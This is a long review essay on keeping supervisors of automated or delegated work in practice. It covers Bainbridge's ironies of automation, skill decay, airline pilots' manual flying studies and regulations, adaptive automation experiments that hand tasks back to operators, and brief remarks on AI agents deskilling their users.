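# Keeping people who direct automated or delegated work in practice at the work itself

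## Why people who direct automated work are told to keep doing some of it

Organisations that delegate work to machines or subordinates often ask the people in charge to keep doing a little of it themselves. Some airlines have pilots fly by hand, nuclear plants require licensed staff to work shifts and do simulator drills, Toyota sends managers to the place where a problem arose, and a few firms now set aside working days without AI. The practices differ a lot, but the worry behind them is much the same. Someone who no longer does a task still has to set its goals, judge the results, and sometimes take over when something breaks, all of which requires an understanding they first gained by doing the work.

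The standard statement of the worry is *Ironies of Automation* (1983) by Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London who studied how people control continuous industrial processes. She argued that automating an industrial process can enlarge the problems designers have with its human operators instead of removing them. Barry Strauch, who retired from the US National Transportation Safety Board, recounts that after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear station, managers, designers and regulators called for taking human operators out of such systems altogether. In a later paper, also titled *Ironies of Automation*, he counts Bainbridge among the writers who explained why removing operators would make things worse.

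### Bainbridge's argument

An operator is the person who runs or supervises a machine or process and may have to take it over. A designer who regards operators as slow and unreliable will automate as much of their job as possible. The operators are left with an odd collection of tasks the designer could not automate, plus the duty to watch the automation and step in when it fails.

Taking over from an automated system requires manual skill, which fades without use. In Bainbridge's account, an experienced operator moves a plant to a new output level smoothly, with few adjustments, while a novice makes the output swing above and below the target. The fine sense of how far and when to move a control fades most, so a once-skilled operator who has spent years watching may handle the plant like a novice. When the output starts to swing, that operator can't easily tell a fault in the plant from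 a clumsy correction. People also mostly take over when something has already gone wrong, which requires more skill than normal operation.

Working out what has gone wrong takes knowledge of the process, and this part of the argument matters most for people who never touch a control. People retrieve knowledge easily only if they use it often. Bainbridge gives the example of a school subject that someone passed an exam in and never thought about again. People also acquire this knowledge only by acting on it and seeing the results. Classroom teaching without practical exercises is a poor substitute, because learners have no framework for understanding the material and no practice recalling it during a task. Operators also keep a running picture of what the plant is doing. People who controlled plants by hand came in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to build that picture, but someone who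 has to take over suddenly doesn't have it.

The first people to supervise automated plants were former manual operators, and Bainbridge cautiously reports a concern that the new systems relied on skills that later generations would not have. If people learn a process by working on it, this is a bigger problem than skills fading from disuse, because the first supervisors can perhaps recover a lost ability with a refresher course, but their successors never had it. Calling for someone more senior doesn't help either, because a supervisor who has stopped practising can't take over any better than the operator can.

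Bainbridge thought people could not simply watch the automated work carefully. She cites research in which even highly motivated people could not keep useful visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. The firm also asks a person to check the decisions of a computer it installed because the computer decides better than a person does. The person can at most judge whether a decision looks acceptable, and it is unclear by what standard.

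### Her remedy, and how well the argument has held up

Bainbridge proposed that operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift. "If this suggestion is laughable," she wrote, "then simulator practice must be provided." A very primitive simulator can teach the basic behaviour of a plant, but operators need a high-fidelity one to learn fast, accurate reactions and a dynamic one to learn to detect faults that show up as changes over time. No simulator can present a fault that nobody has thought of, so she wanted training to concentrate more on general problem-solving strategies than on set responses. She also noted that operators get plenty of practice in a plant with frequent alarms, so the most reliable automation may need the largest spending on training.

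Bainbridge did not test these claims herself. She based her argument on other people's studies and offered her remedies as suggestions for discussion. The best-supported part of the argument is skill decay, the loss of a learned ability when a person doesn't use it. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), a meta-analysis of 457 reports on skills with a physical component, found that losses grow with the length of disuse. Thinking skills may decay faster. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) cites older research in which performance on cognitive and accuracy-based tasks declined faster than on physical ones, and in which airline pilots kept their manual control better than the thinking that hand-flying requires. If that is right, the loss of manual skill, which Bainbridge put first, is the lesser danger.

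Accidents are weaker evidence, though people often cite them. Strauch describes a cruise ship whose captain and staff captain entered the wrong sea state into the navigation system and raised its steering limit to silence alarms. The second mate, who didn't know about these settings, then took over the steering by hand, and the ship swung harder and harder until it heeled to 24 degrees. The accident injured 298 of the 4,454 people aboard. Investigators blamed the settings and poor training in using the navigation system. Although the accident looks much like Bainbridge's oscillating plant, Strauch gives no indication that the mate's steering had deteriorated from lack of practice.

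A 2010 pipeline rupture in Michigan fits the theory better. Controllers misread the alarms for more than 17 hours, the supervisors they called in agreed with the misreading, and over 800,000 gallons of oil escaped. But Strauch picked accidents that match the theory. Strauch also reports that serious accidents have become much rarer since 1983, when two or three major air transport accidents a year were not unusual in the United States, and credits better hardware and software for part of the improvement. The case for practice therefore has to rest on the failures that remain, not on a claim that automation has made these industries more dangerous overall.

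### Doing, watching and rehearsing

A person can stay in contact with work by doing it, by watching it, or by rehearsing it in a simulator or drill. Some experimental evidence suggests that these are not interchangeable, though organisations tend to treat them as if they were.

In the late 1970s Kessel and Wickens, in *The Internal Model*, had eighteen students either steer a cursor after a moving target with a joystick or watch a simulated autopilot do the same. To simulate a fault, the experimenters changed how the cursor responded at unpredictable moments, and the students pulled a trigger when they noticed. Those who were steering noticed faster and more accurately. After three days one group switched from steering to watching, another switched from watching to steering, and a control group watched throughout.

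People who had steered first were better at watching than people who started with watching. Three days of watching had brought the control group no such gain, so familiarity with the laboratory doesn't explain the difference. People who had watched first had a small advantage when they began to steer, but it was not statistically reliable and was gone by the second day of testing. Kessel and Wickens (1982) also concluded in the journal version, *The Transfer of Failure-Detection Skills between Monitoring and Controlling Dynamic Systems*, that practice at controlling carries over to monitoring but not the other way round.

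An experiment with six students per group, who played a tracking game for less than a week, is weak evidence for a staffing policy, and other experiments on noticing faults had the opposite result. Gawron (2019), in *Is Something Wrong?*, reviews a 1977 study in which fifteen professional pilots landed a flight simulator with no visibility. They were slower to notice a failure in the part of the flight path they were flying by hand than in a part the autopilot was flying, and they missed failures only in the hand-flown part. Gawron finds an explanation from the engineer W. B. Rouse plausible. Rouse proposed that controlling a system helps people notice faults if the controls give useful clues and the work leaves them enough attention to pick up those clues, and that otherwise it only adds to their workload.

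But this disagreement is about what people notice while they are doing the work themselves. The case for requiring practice depends on whether an hour of doing the work today makes people better supervisors next week. The pilots' study provides no evidence on this, and the results from the Illinois students are still mildly encouraging.

The value of rehearsal depends on transfer, the extent to which practice in one setting improves performance in another. The Michigan controllers had trained on simulators, but according to Strauch the sessions had become routine, and the controllers did not recognise a real rupture when it came. Bainbridge's point about unknown faults applies here, but people also learn to pass the particular drills they are given.

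Watching people work differs from watching a machine because people can answer questions. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) distinguishes "work-as-imagined", how people assume a job gets done, from "work-as-done", how it actually gets done. In one of its examples, anaesthetic teams with a new monitoring system had to assign labels, zero the sensors and rearrange the display before every heart operation, and they came to call the result the "normal" screen. A hospital administrator who had read the manual would not have known about these steps. In recent projects, Dekker and fellow researchers have asked workers questions such as what is the stupidest thing the organisation makes them do. Toyota requires managers to go and see a problem for themselves, on the assumption that this kind of contact is worth their time.

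### Operators and goal-setters

The administrator in that example is a goal-setter, someone who decides what an organisation or a machine should achieve and leaves others to carry it out, rather than an operator. Most goal-setters will never take over the controls in an emergency, so the botched takeover that worried Bainbridge is mostly not a risk for them. They risk asking for the wrong thing, or accepting a bad result because they no longer know what a good one looks like. Bainbridge was writing about operators, and the experiments on noticing faults used pilots or students who played the operator's part, so citing this literature in favour of sending executives to the shop floor stretches it beyond what it studied.

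AI has made the groups harder to tell apart. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that someone who uses an AI agent (a program that carries out many steps of a task by itself) is both pursuing their own goal and supervising the machine. They extend Bainbridge's argument to these users and recommend that people regularly do the underlying task without AI, or rotate between assisted and unassisted versions of it. They have not tested either measure.

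They address the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to weigh, while an agent takes actions that need the user's approval. That seems to explain correctly why supervising agents is harder, but it doesn't show that unaided practice would make anyone better at it.

Bainbridge's point about successors has come back in the same debate. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that when a task takes a long time to master, fully automating the junior jobs may leave people no way to become experts. *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) similarly predicts that juniors in product innovation who no longer generate ideas or draft communications would miss the work that builds tacit judgment. Here the worry does extend to people who set goals, since today's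 juniors will later choose what to build. Both claims are forecasts that would take years to test properly.

### What a study can measure

Much of the confusion in this area comes from the word "skill", which people use for at least four things that a study could measure:

- Manual skill: how fast and how accurately a person performs the task, ideally with the automation switched off (their unaided performance).
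- Alertness to machine faults: how many faults a person notices, and how quickly.
- Knowledge of the process: whether a person can predict what the system will do, or diagnose a fault they have never seen.
- Judgment about goals: whether a person chooses aims worth pursuing, and recognises when a result has missed the point.

Good results on one of these are not evidence about another. Tatel (2023), in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, stresses this even for the most similar items on the list. A novice chef may know every step of a difficult recipe and still be unable to cook it under time pressure, so reciting the steps is weak evidence of being able to carry them out. Judgment about goals is even less similar. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes human judgment as "knowing what to want and what counts as success". The joystick experiment did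 not test this, because the experimenters told the students what to want (keep the cursor on the target) and what counted as success.

The outcomes are arguably still linked, because knowing how the work gets done plausibly helps people set good goals. People with this knowledge can tell which goals are feasible, what those goals require and where the official figures are misleading. An administrator who has never heard of the "normal" screen may well set a turnaround time for operating theatres that staff can't meet safely. This doesn't settle how much goal-setters need to know, or whether they have to learn it by doing the work rather than by asking someone who does. Manual skill is less likely to help, since a hospital executive who is good at bedside procedures has no obvious advantage in deciding which wards to expand.

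The link could also weaken as machines improve. Bainbridge wrote that a person can follow a computer's decisions in detail only if the computer uses methods and works at a pace that the person can follow. When a machine does the job quite differently, practicing the human method maintains knowledge of the task and its pitfalls, but much less knowledge of how that machine will fail.

Judgment about goals is also harder to study. An experimenter can plant a fault and time the response because the right answer is known in advance. With goals, no right answer is known in advance, and the results arrive late and depend on many other things. Researchers could test directly whether doing the work affects this judgment by randomly assigning people who set goals either to keep doing some of the work or to stop. Judges who don't know which group each person was in would then compare the goals they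 set.

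## Airline pilots who fly by hand to stay in practice

Bainbridge wanted operators to take manual control for a short period in each shift. Airlines are well placed to try this, because a pilot can switch off the automation during an ordinary flight, practise for a few minutes and switch it back on. The evidence from airlines is only indirectly relevant to people who set goals, because pilots are operators and researchers have tested their manual skill, alertness to faults and knowledge of the aircraft, but not their judgment about goals.

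### What pilots switch off, and when

An airliner has several automatic systems that a pilot can switch off separately. The autopilot moves the controls, and the autothrust (or autothrottle) sets engine power. The flight director calculates the steering the route requires and displays it as a cue, so a pilot who switches off only the autopilot may just be following cues. The flight management computer stores the route, tracks the aircraft's position and draws the map.

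In the mildest form of hand-flying, the pilot turns off the autopilot and leaves everything else on. A pilot who also turns off the autothrust has to manage speed, and one who turns off the flight director too is flying on "raw data", which means reading the basic instruments and deciding how to respond. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) counts all of these as manual flight, which its advisory circular *Flightpath Management* (AC 120-123, 2022) defines as physically controlling pitch, roll, yaw or thrust. A pilot who tells a survey that they hand-fly regularly may therefore never fly without the flight director.

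Airline pilots do most of their hand-flying near the ground, and only briefly. *Manual Flight Operations* (2024), an advisory from RASG-PA, a regional aviation safety group for the Americas, reports flight data from three large airlines, where manual flight averaged less than five minutes per flight. Pilots generally can't practise in cruise because airliners usually cruise in airspace with reduced vertical spacing between aircraft, where the autopilot is mandatory.

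### What regulators require and what they recommend

The firm requirements mostly concern training. US airlines must train their pilots to hand-fly manoeuvres including stalls, recoveries from unusual attitudes, flight with unreliable airspeed readings, and a take-off and an instrument approach with a failed engine. The FAA doubts that such exercises show much about a pilot's underlying skill, because many are well known and repetitive. It suggests adding unexpected ones, such as a visual approach from 20 miles out with no flight director, autothrust or guidance from air traffic control.

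Leonidov (2025), in *Methods for Preventing the Degradation of Manual Flying Skills*, reviewed the US, European and international rules and found no specific requirement for pilots to practise manual flying more often than at the annual proficiency check. The US does have recency requirements, rules that a licence holder must have performed a task within a stated recent period. A private pilot who hasn't flown for almost two years can still fly alone in good visibility, but loses the right to fly on instruments after six months. These limits reflect research from around 1970, in which pilots who stopped flying for four months kept their hand-eye skills but lost much of their ability to recall procedures and keep track of position. However, an airline pilot who flies 600 hours a year with the autopilot on can satisfy a limit on time away from flying while getting little practice at flying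 by hand.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) revised its advice on manual flying in June 2025. EASA's *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025) encourages airlines to emphasise manual flying in training and, "when feasible", on ordinary flights. It advises them to choose these opportunities based on workload, altitude, weather, traffic and the crew's experience, and to write the conditions into their manuals. EASA judged that the problem did not warrant a binding directive.

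The FAA's advice is also non-binding but goes further. The FAA wants airlines to encourage pilots to hand-fly the whole departure and arrival at least periodically, and potentially the entire flight. It says the captain should decide case by case, without blanket rules such as a ban on hand-flying at night. EASA mentions this advice in its own bulletin but says airlines should first assess carefully when pilots can practise. The main US pilots' union is closer to the FAA. In *Union Urges 'Back-to-Basics' Approach to Pilot Skills*, Ewing reports that the union's first vice president wants pilots to hand-fly regularly, even up to cruising altitude.

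The FAA also advises against quotas, such as ten hours of manual flying a month, unless validated scientific evidence supports them. This is sensible, and it suggests nobody knows how much practice a pilot needs. Leonidov tries to estimate this with a forgetting curve, R(t) = R(0)e^(−λt), where R is skill, t is the time without practice and λ is the rate of forgetting. Leonidov assumes that thinking skills fall by about 30% in four months and sets the minimum at 80% of the original level. On those figures, a pilot would need practice roughly every two and a half months. The formula is fine as an illustration, but it can't justify a quota, because Leonidov takes the 30% from a NASA study that tested each pilot only once and so could not have measured a rate of decline.

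### What pilots could still do without the automation

*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014), a NASA study, remains one of the most detailed tests of what airline pilots can do when the automation is off. Sixteen working Boeing 747-400 pilots, averaging nearly 18,000 flight hours, each took part in a simulator session of about five hours. A second pilot, working for the researchers, carried out routine tasks on request but gave no advice. The simulated flights went to Memphis, where most of the participants had never flown.

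To test hand control, the researchers had the pilots fly an arrival with all the automation on, with only the autopilot off, and on raw data. In the two hand-flown conditions, the pilots also flew an approach and a missed approach (abandoning the landing and climbing away). The flight management computer supplied the route throughout. The researchers counted an error when a pilot strayed by more than 10 knots or 300 feet, or let the course needle swing all the way to its stop.

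By this standard the pilots did well. During the arrival they left the assigned course once in 48 attempts on raw data and never in the other conditions. They missed 4 of 48 speed targets with all the automation on, 11 with the autopilot off and 7 on raw data, but these differences were not statistically significant. They had more trouble with speed in the missed approach, failing to meet 12 of 32 targets in one hand-flown condition and 2 of 32 in the other, though the paper's table and text are inconsistent about which condition was worse. Casner and colleagues concluded that the pilots' hand-control and instrument-scanning skills were largely intact, if rusty. Only two of the sixteen pilots had said they practised on raw data at least sometimes.

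The pilots did much worse when the researchers took away the flight management computer and asked them to navigate by radio beacons, which none of them had been practising. They could still use the equipment, and fifteen of the sixteen tuned the beacon correctly, but they had trouble keeping track of the flight. Four pilots read an altitude off the chart, said it aloud and then failed to descend to it. Seven were wrong by two nautical miles or more about where they had to abandon the landing, and three descended below the minimum altitude. One pilot made none of these errors.

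The researchers also disabled the system that announces instrument failures, and they introduced three faults. The table shows how many of the sixteen pilots responded in each way.

| Fault | Said something was wrong | Checked other instruments | Diagnosed it | What happened to the flight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lagging | 16 | 11 | 13 | 12 strayed from their altitude |
| Heading indicator wrong | 15 | 10 | 9 | 6 strayed from their heading |
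| All airspeed readings wrong | 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 set off the stall warning |

Nearly all the pilots noticed that something was wrong, but about a third did not look across the cockpit for an altimeter or heading indicator that was still working. All five who skipped the altimeter check strayed from their altitude. The airspeed fault was harder because no correct reading was available. Half the pilots set off the stall warning four or more times, and one set it off thirteen times.

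The study didn't measure a decline directly, because the researchers had no earlier scores for the same pilots. They inferred one from the pilots' reports of strong early training and little practice since. That inference is plausible for navigating by beacon, which all sixteen said they had practised a lot as students. It is less certain for diagnosing strange instrument readings, because some of them may never have been good at that.

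### A test with worse results for hand control

*Diminishing Skills?* (Gillen, 2010) had found airline pilots much weaker at basic flying. Gillen, an airline captain, studied 30 pilots from US carriers during their regular training cycle. Each flew a take-off, an instrument landing approach, a holding pattern (a racetrack-shaped path aircraft fly while waiting), a missed approach and an engine failure during take-off. The pilots had no briefing, autothrottle, flight director, flight management computer or map. A check pilot graded each manoeuvre from 1 to 5, where 4 meant flying to the standard of the US airline transport licence and 3 meant small deviations, promptly corrected.

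The average grade was below 4 on all five manoeuvres. It was highest for take-offs, at 3.2, and lowest for holding, at less than 2.4. All 30 pilots had agreed beforehand that they could fly a take-off with an engine failure, an instrument approach and a missed approach on raw data, and more than half had agreed strongly.

These results are compatible with Casner's because the two studies measured different things. A group of pilots could easily pass Casner's test of hand control and fail Gillen's. For example, a pilot who drifted a little and corrected it would get a 3 from Gillen's check pilot, which is below the licence standard. Casner and colleagues would count the same flying as error-free as long as the needle didn't reach full deflection and the altitude and speed stayed within limits.

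Gillen's manoeuvres also required more thinking. Casner's pilots could follow the computer's route while the researchers tested their hand-flying, but Gillen's pilots had to work out their own position. Pilots rarely fly a holding pattern on raw data, and they have to keep track of where they are throughout. The low grade for the holding pattern may reflect the same weakness in navigation that Casner and colleagues found. Together, the studies suggest that pilots of that period could follow a given path safely, though less precisely than their licence required, and were worse at working out the path themselves.

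### What newer research adds

Both studies are now more than ten years old. The FAA-funded *Cognitive Skill Degradation* (Lubold, Finseth and colleagues, 2024) looked more closely at the thinking skills. Eight of its 24 pilots were current, eight had last flown an Airbus A320 or Boeing 737 between six and twelve months earlier, and eight had been away for one to two years. Each flew a simulated trip from Phoenix to Los Angeles, and the researchers analysed what they said and did.

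Knowledge of how the flight management system and the autopilot's modes work together seemed to fade more than knowledge of engines or basic flight control. Gathering and combining information and making estimates seemed to suffer more than planning, predicting or communicating. Half of the pilots struggled to program and verify a holding pattern, but this was unrelated to how long they had been away, so time away can't be the whole explanation. Lubold and colleagues suggest that changes in technology may be part of it, and that pilots who always do a task the same way may stop exercising the skill behind it.

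These findings are tentative because each group had only four pilots in each aircraft type. They also concern pilots who had stopped flying, while the usual worry is about pilots who fly regularly with the automation on. Still, if knowledge of the automation is among the first things to fade, hand-flying won't restore it, and a pilot returning from a long absence would need to practise programming the computer as well as steering.

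*ICAO Study*, by Massy-Beresford and Broderick, reports on a study by a working group of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation. The group concluded that training and guidance have not kept up with technical advances in the cockpit, leaving many pilots too reliant on automation and deficient in basic hand-flying. ICAO published the study as Circular 361. ICAO's *Supporting Enhancements in Pilot Competence*, a 2025 paper from the United States and the international pilots' federation, cites the circular as a reason to reconsider how ICAO defines some of the competencies pilots must have.

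### What airlines allow, and what pilots say stops them

IATA, the airlines' trade association, gives the widest picture of airline policy in its *Aircraft Handling and Manual Flying Skills Report* (2020), which is based on answers from 5,650 pilots. Of those who answered the question, 36% said their airline allowed and supported hand-flying without limits. In a separate question, 69% said it did so within specific limits. The two sets of answers are slightly inconsistent, as IATA acknowledges, probably because even permissive airlines have some limits.

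These are shares of pilots, not airlines, so a few large carriers could account for many of the answers. Still, the regional differences are too large to dismiss. About 57% of pilots based in Europe reported a policy without limits, compared with 29% in Asia-Pacific and 13% in the Middle East and North Africa. The figure for North America was 55%, but only 222 pilots there answered. Some pilots said they were allowed to turn off the autopilot only below 10,000 feet and were never allowed to turn off the autothrust.

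Pilots who are allowed to fly by hand don't necessarily get much practice. When IATA asked pilots how many of their approaches they flew with the autopilot, autothrust and flight director all off, 53% of those who answered said none. Only 19% said they never flew an approach with the autopilot off. So pilots who fly by hand commonly keep some automation on, which may include the flight director's steering guidance.

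IATA also asked pilots when they would choose not to hand-fly. They mostly mentioned bad weather and poor visibility, then traffic and fatigue. These are good reasons, and most are on EASA's list of things for airlines to consider. But they mean a tired crew flying into busy airports may go weeks without a suitable occasion to hand-fly.

Some pilots said they avoid flying by hand because they fear that managers will hold any deviations against them. Airlines record data from their flights and use software to flag deviations from normal speeds, heights and angles, a practice called flight data monitoring (FDM). A hand-flown approach is more likely to contain a deviation. One pilot wrote that "FDM is used to punish pilots". Another wrote that the manuals seemed to encourage manual flying while the airline's safety culture discouraged it. Hollnagel and Dekker describe this same gap between work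 as managers imagine it and work as people do it.

People who run airline training report the same fear. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) describes a survey of training heads, training managers and chief pilots at 22 or 23 airlines (the article gives both numbers). All the European airlines said they practised manual flying both in simulators and on ordinary flights, while 17% of the whole sample, or about four airlines, used only simulators. Respondents mentioned pilots who avoided hand-flying so that they would not appear in the monitoring data. They also said that less experienced pilots, who should practise more if the purpose is to build skill, practised less than experienced ones.

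In the same survey, 30% of respondents admitted they had limited knowledge of how well their own pilots could fly by hand. These respondents decide what the pilots should practise. Monitoring data may not help them much, because if managers reward a low number of deviations, pilots can achieve it by leaving the autopilot on, even as their hand-flying skill fades.

RASG-PA advises airlines to accept more variation from pilots who are practising and to dispel the fear of punishment, and IATA wants airlines to monitor manual flying without penalising anyone. EASA recommends tracking the number, size and pattern of deviations so that airlines can balance the benefits of hand-flying against its drawbacks. Such tracking is also reasonable, but an airline that does it clumsily would create the same fear that pilots describe.

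### Whether hand-flying keeps pilots good

The best evidence that practice helps comes from a comparison of short-haul and long-haul pilots. For *Flying the Needles*, Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) randomly selected 126 airline pilots, divided equally among captains and first officers on each kind of fleet. Every pilot flew an approach on raw data in a simulator, and the researchers measured how far they strayed from the radio beams that lead to the runway. Fleet type was the strongest predictor of accuracy, and the long-haul pilots did worse. Recent practice mattered more than time since flight school.

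The likely explanation is the number of take-offs and landings. Gillen estimates that a short-haul pilot may make 12 to 15 of each in a 20-hour assignment, while a long-haul pilot typically makes two. Gillen found no significant difference between pilots of wide-body and narrow-body aircraft, but the study included only 12 wide-body pilots and used a five-point scale. It could easily have missed a difference, so Haslbeck and Hoermann's result deserves more weight.

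The study still doesn't test the policy that regulators recommend. The researchers picked pilots at random from each group, but the pilots had not ended up on long-haul or short-haul fleets at random, and the fleets differ in aircraft and routes as well as in practice. The short-haul pilots also got their extra practice from the job, so the study doesn't show whether a long-haul pilot would improve by turning the autopilot off for an extra ten minutes per flight. Comparing pilots who choose to hand-fly with those who don't wouldn't show this either, since confident and skilful pilots probably hand-fly more. An airline could find out by asking a randomly chosen half of its long-haul pilots to hand-fly more for a year, then comparing the two halves in an unannounced simulator exercise.

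Lost hand-flying skill may also come back quickly. RASG-PA cites a 2011 master's thesis reporting that pilots regained up to 75% of their proficiency after as little as five minutes of practice. If that is right, an occasional refresher might do nearly as much good as constant practice. In an emergency, though, a pilot may not have five minutes to practice.

The evidence that hand-flying preserves thinking skills is weaker. Eleven of the sixteen pilots in Casner and colleagues' study said they at least sometimes flew with the autopilot off to keep their skills sharp, yet fifteen of the sixteen made a significant error when they had to navigate without the computer. Pilots who had practised handling puzzling instrument readings in their airline's training dealt with the three faults no better than the other pilots. The researchers suspect that such training covers only a few familiar failures.

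More encouragingly, pilots' minds wandered less in the same study when they flew with less automation. The researchers interrupted them about every two minutes to ask what they were thinking about. The pilots were thinking about something unrelated to the flight 20% of the time with the automation on, 12% with the autopilot off and 7% on raw data. Pilots whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings during the airspeed fault (0.76).

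With only sixteen people, the correlation is weak evidence that hand-flying preserves the skills that depend on attention by keeping a pilot's mind on the flight. Some pilots may be both more distractible and worse at navigation. The extra attention during hand-flying may also go to steering rather than to the route. Kessel and Wickens found that practice at steering made students better at noticing faults later, but the students only had to notice that something had changed. Casner's pilots also noticed the faults, but then had trouble working out what to do about them.

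It is safer to practise the thinking skills directly. Casner and colleagues recommend more raw-data flying, because following the flight director's cues probably isn't enough to keep pilots' instrument scanning sharp. They also recommend practising navigation and diagnosis more often, perhaps on computer-based simulators. Finally, they suggest that pilots follow the automation's work more actively, though they doubt how far people can keep their minds on a system that seldom fails. By this reasoning, an approach flown on raw data with the map off is much better practice than one with only the autopilot off.

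### What it costs

According to EASA, automation lowers workload and leaves crews freer to monitor the flight. A pilot who is flying by hand has less attention for other tasks, so the other pilot has to take on more. Regulators therefore want pilots to practise hand-flying in quiet conditions, although they may need the skill most in difficult ones.

Practice on ordinary flights also exposes passengers to some risk. At one airline outside Europe, according to Halldale, 25 to 30% of pilots began to use a significant amount of rudder on approach after turning off the autopilot. Their landings were not necessarily bad enough to be flagged. Their use of rudder is evidence that they need practice, but also a reason to hesitate before letting them practice with passengers on board. But Sunjoo Advani, whose company ran the survey of airlines, argues that simulators can't replace real flights because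 they are forgiving and lack real weather, traffic and fatigue.

Airlines have to weigh this risk against the accidents that better skills might prevent. Loss of control in flight is the leading cause of fatal airline accidents, according to IATA. Leonidov counted 73 loss-of-control events between 2010 and 2024 and found that reports on 41 of them cited weak manual skills, late recognition of what the aircraft was doing or wrong control inputs. That grouping is too broad to show how many of the crews were out of practice. RASG-PA also cites the crash of Asiana flight 214, for which investigators listed a lack of manual proficiency as a contributing factor, but warns that one extreme case may not reflect a statistical pattern.

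Nobody seems to have good figures for how much skill pilots gain from hand-flying or how much risk it adds, which helps explain why the FAA and EASA give different advice. If a hand-flown approach in good weather is almost as safe as an automated one, the FAA's support for hand-flying makes more sense, because even a small gain in skill would justify it. EASA's caution makes more sense if hand-flying often leads to approaches that are too fast, too high or badly lined up.

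Flying by hand probably adds little to fuel costs, because pilots currently do it for only a few minutes per flight. A hand-flown climb or descent may use slightly more fuel, and IATA reports that some airlines require as much automation as possible, partly for efficiency. The extra fuel would matter more if pilots regularly flew by hand up to cruising altitude, as the US union would like.

Adding manual exercises to simulator training means lengthening the sessions or dropping something else, while practice on an ordinary flight takes almost no additional paid time because the pilots are already at work. Long-haul pilots benefit least from practice on ordinary flights, although Haslbeck and Hoermann's results suggest that they need practice most. They make few landings, and on the longest flights they share those with relief pilots. The FAA wants airlines to give these crews regular time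 at the controls, which means changing rosters or paying for more simulator time.

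## Experiments that hand an automated task back to a person

Airline pilots mostly decide for themselves when to switch off the automation, and many rarely do. A designer could instead build a system that returns a task to the person at certain moments. This is one form of adaptive automation, in which a system shifts tasks between machine and person during operation. Psychologists have tested it in simulators since around 1990, and some of their experiments come close to the short manual spells that Bainbridge proposed. Participants acted as operators, and the researchers mainly measured their workload, how many machine faults they noticed and how well they did their other tasks.

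Adaptive automation can also take a task away from someone who has too much to do, rather than hand one back. Many studies cover only this use or combine the two, so a finding that adaptive automation improves performance isn't always evidence for giving people work back.

### What triggers a handover

*The Adaptive Function Allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) program* (Morrison, 1993) collects seven papers from a US Navy research programme on adaptive cockpits. Designers of such systems have to choose what triggers a change of control. The table shows the main options, and *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Hilburn and colleagues, 1991) discusses them in more detail.

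| Trigger | What the system has to measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule or model | Time on the task, or whatever else a theory uses to predict lapses | Can miss how this particular person is doing |
| Event | Something in the environment, such as the number of targets on a radar screen | Assumes that the event changes the person's workload |
| Performance | Speed and accuracy of the person's responses | Reacts only after performance has dropped |
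| Physiological signal | Heart rate, pupil size or brain activity | Depends on how well the signal tracks workload |

A performance trigger needs responses to score, but people who supervise a highly automated system make few visible ones. Scoring is even harder when the aim is to catch people who have stopped noticing the machine's mistakes, because the system can't score them on faults it failed to detect. Experimenters get around this by planting faults. An employer could plant fake faults too, but would have to keep doing so for as long as the system was in use.

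Physiological triggers avoid this problem but need more equipment. *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, a US Army study by Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2026), describes the usual arrangement, in which sensors record signals such as heart rate variability and pupil diameter, a model uses them to estimate workload or fatigue, and the system reassigns tasks when the estimate approaches a threshold. How well a trigger works can depend on how much of the task is reassigned. *Adaptive function allocation for human-machine systems* compares heart-rate and performance triggers, each combined with either a complete or a partial change in who did the task. People made about 114% more errors with a heart-rate trigger and a partial change than with the other combinations, which did not differ significantly from each other.

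### A ten-minute return to manual control

Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tested whether doing a task for a short time makes people better at supervising it afterwards. In a simulated flight, participants simultaneously tracked a moving target, managed the aircraft's fuel, and supervised a computer that was monitoring the engines. The computer missed some engine faults, which the participants were supposed to catch.

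In the shorter of two reports titled *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) explain how the faults worked in an earlier experiment with the same kind of simulator. A pointer on one of four gauges shifted away from the centre. Normally a red light came on and the computer corrected the fault within four seconds. When the computer failed, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press the right key.

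The 1996 experiment had three 30-minute sessions. In the middle ten-minute block of the second session, after 40 minutes with the automation on, one group took over the engine task and then gave it back to the computer. In another group, people took over only if they had been catching too few faults. Control participants left the task to the computer throughout.

An early account in Morrison's collection covers 18 people who were not pilots. During the first 40 minutes, all the groups noticed only about 35% of the faults that the computer missed. After the ten minutes of manual control, the two adaptive groups noticed an average of about 62%. Another paper in the collection reports that in the first block after the computer resumed the engine task, the adaptive groups noticed about 60% and the control group about 30%.

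The gap then narrowed over the remaining half hour. According to a third paper in the collection, the decline after the manual period was about as fast as the original one, which suggests that the ten minutes restored people's attention but didn't make it last longer. The researchers therefore tried returning the task to participants twice, about half an hour apart. Participants improved after each return, and their overall detection rate was significantly better than before the first return. The researchers suggested that repeated returns might prevent the problem indefinitely, but they had only tested this over two hours.

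Experienced pilots also benefited from returning to manual control, although they started from a higher level. In a separate comparison without such returns, eight pilots caught about 70% of the faults when they did the engine task by hand and about 55% when backing up the computer. People without pilot training fell much further, from over 75% to about 32%. Studies that use only novices may therefore exaggerate how inattentive professionals become and how much they would gain from a return to manual control.

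The two ways of triggering the return worked about equally well, but this is weak evidence that the trigger doesn't matter. The performance-based group averaged 35% against a cut-off of 57%. Most of its members were probably below it, so both methods would have handed the task back to nearly everyone.

### Why it might have worked

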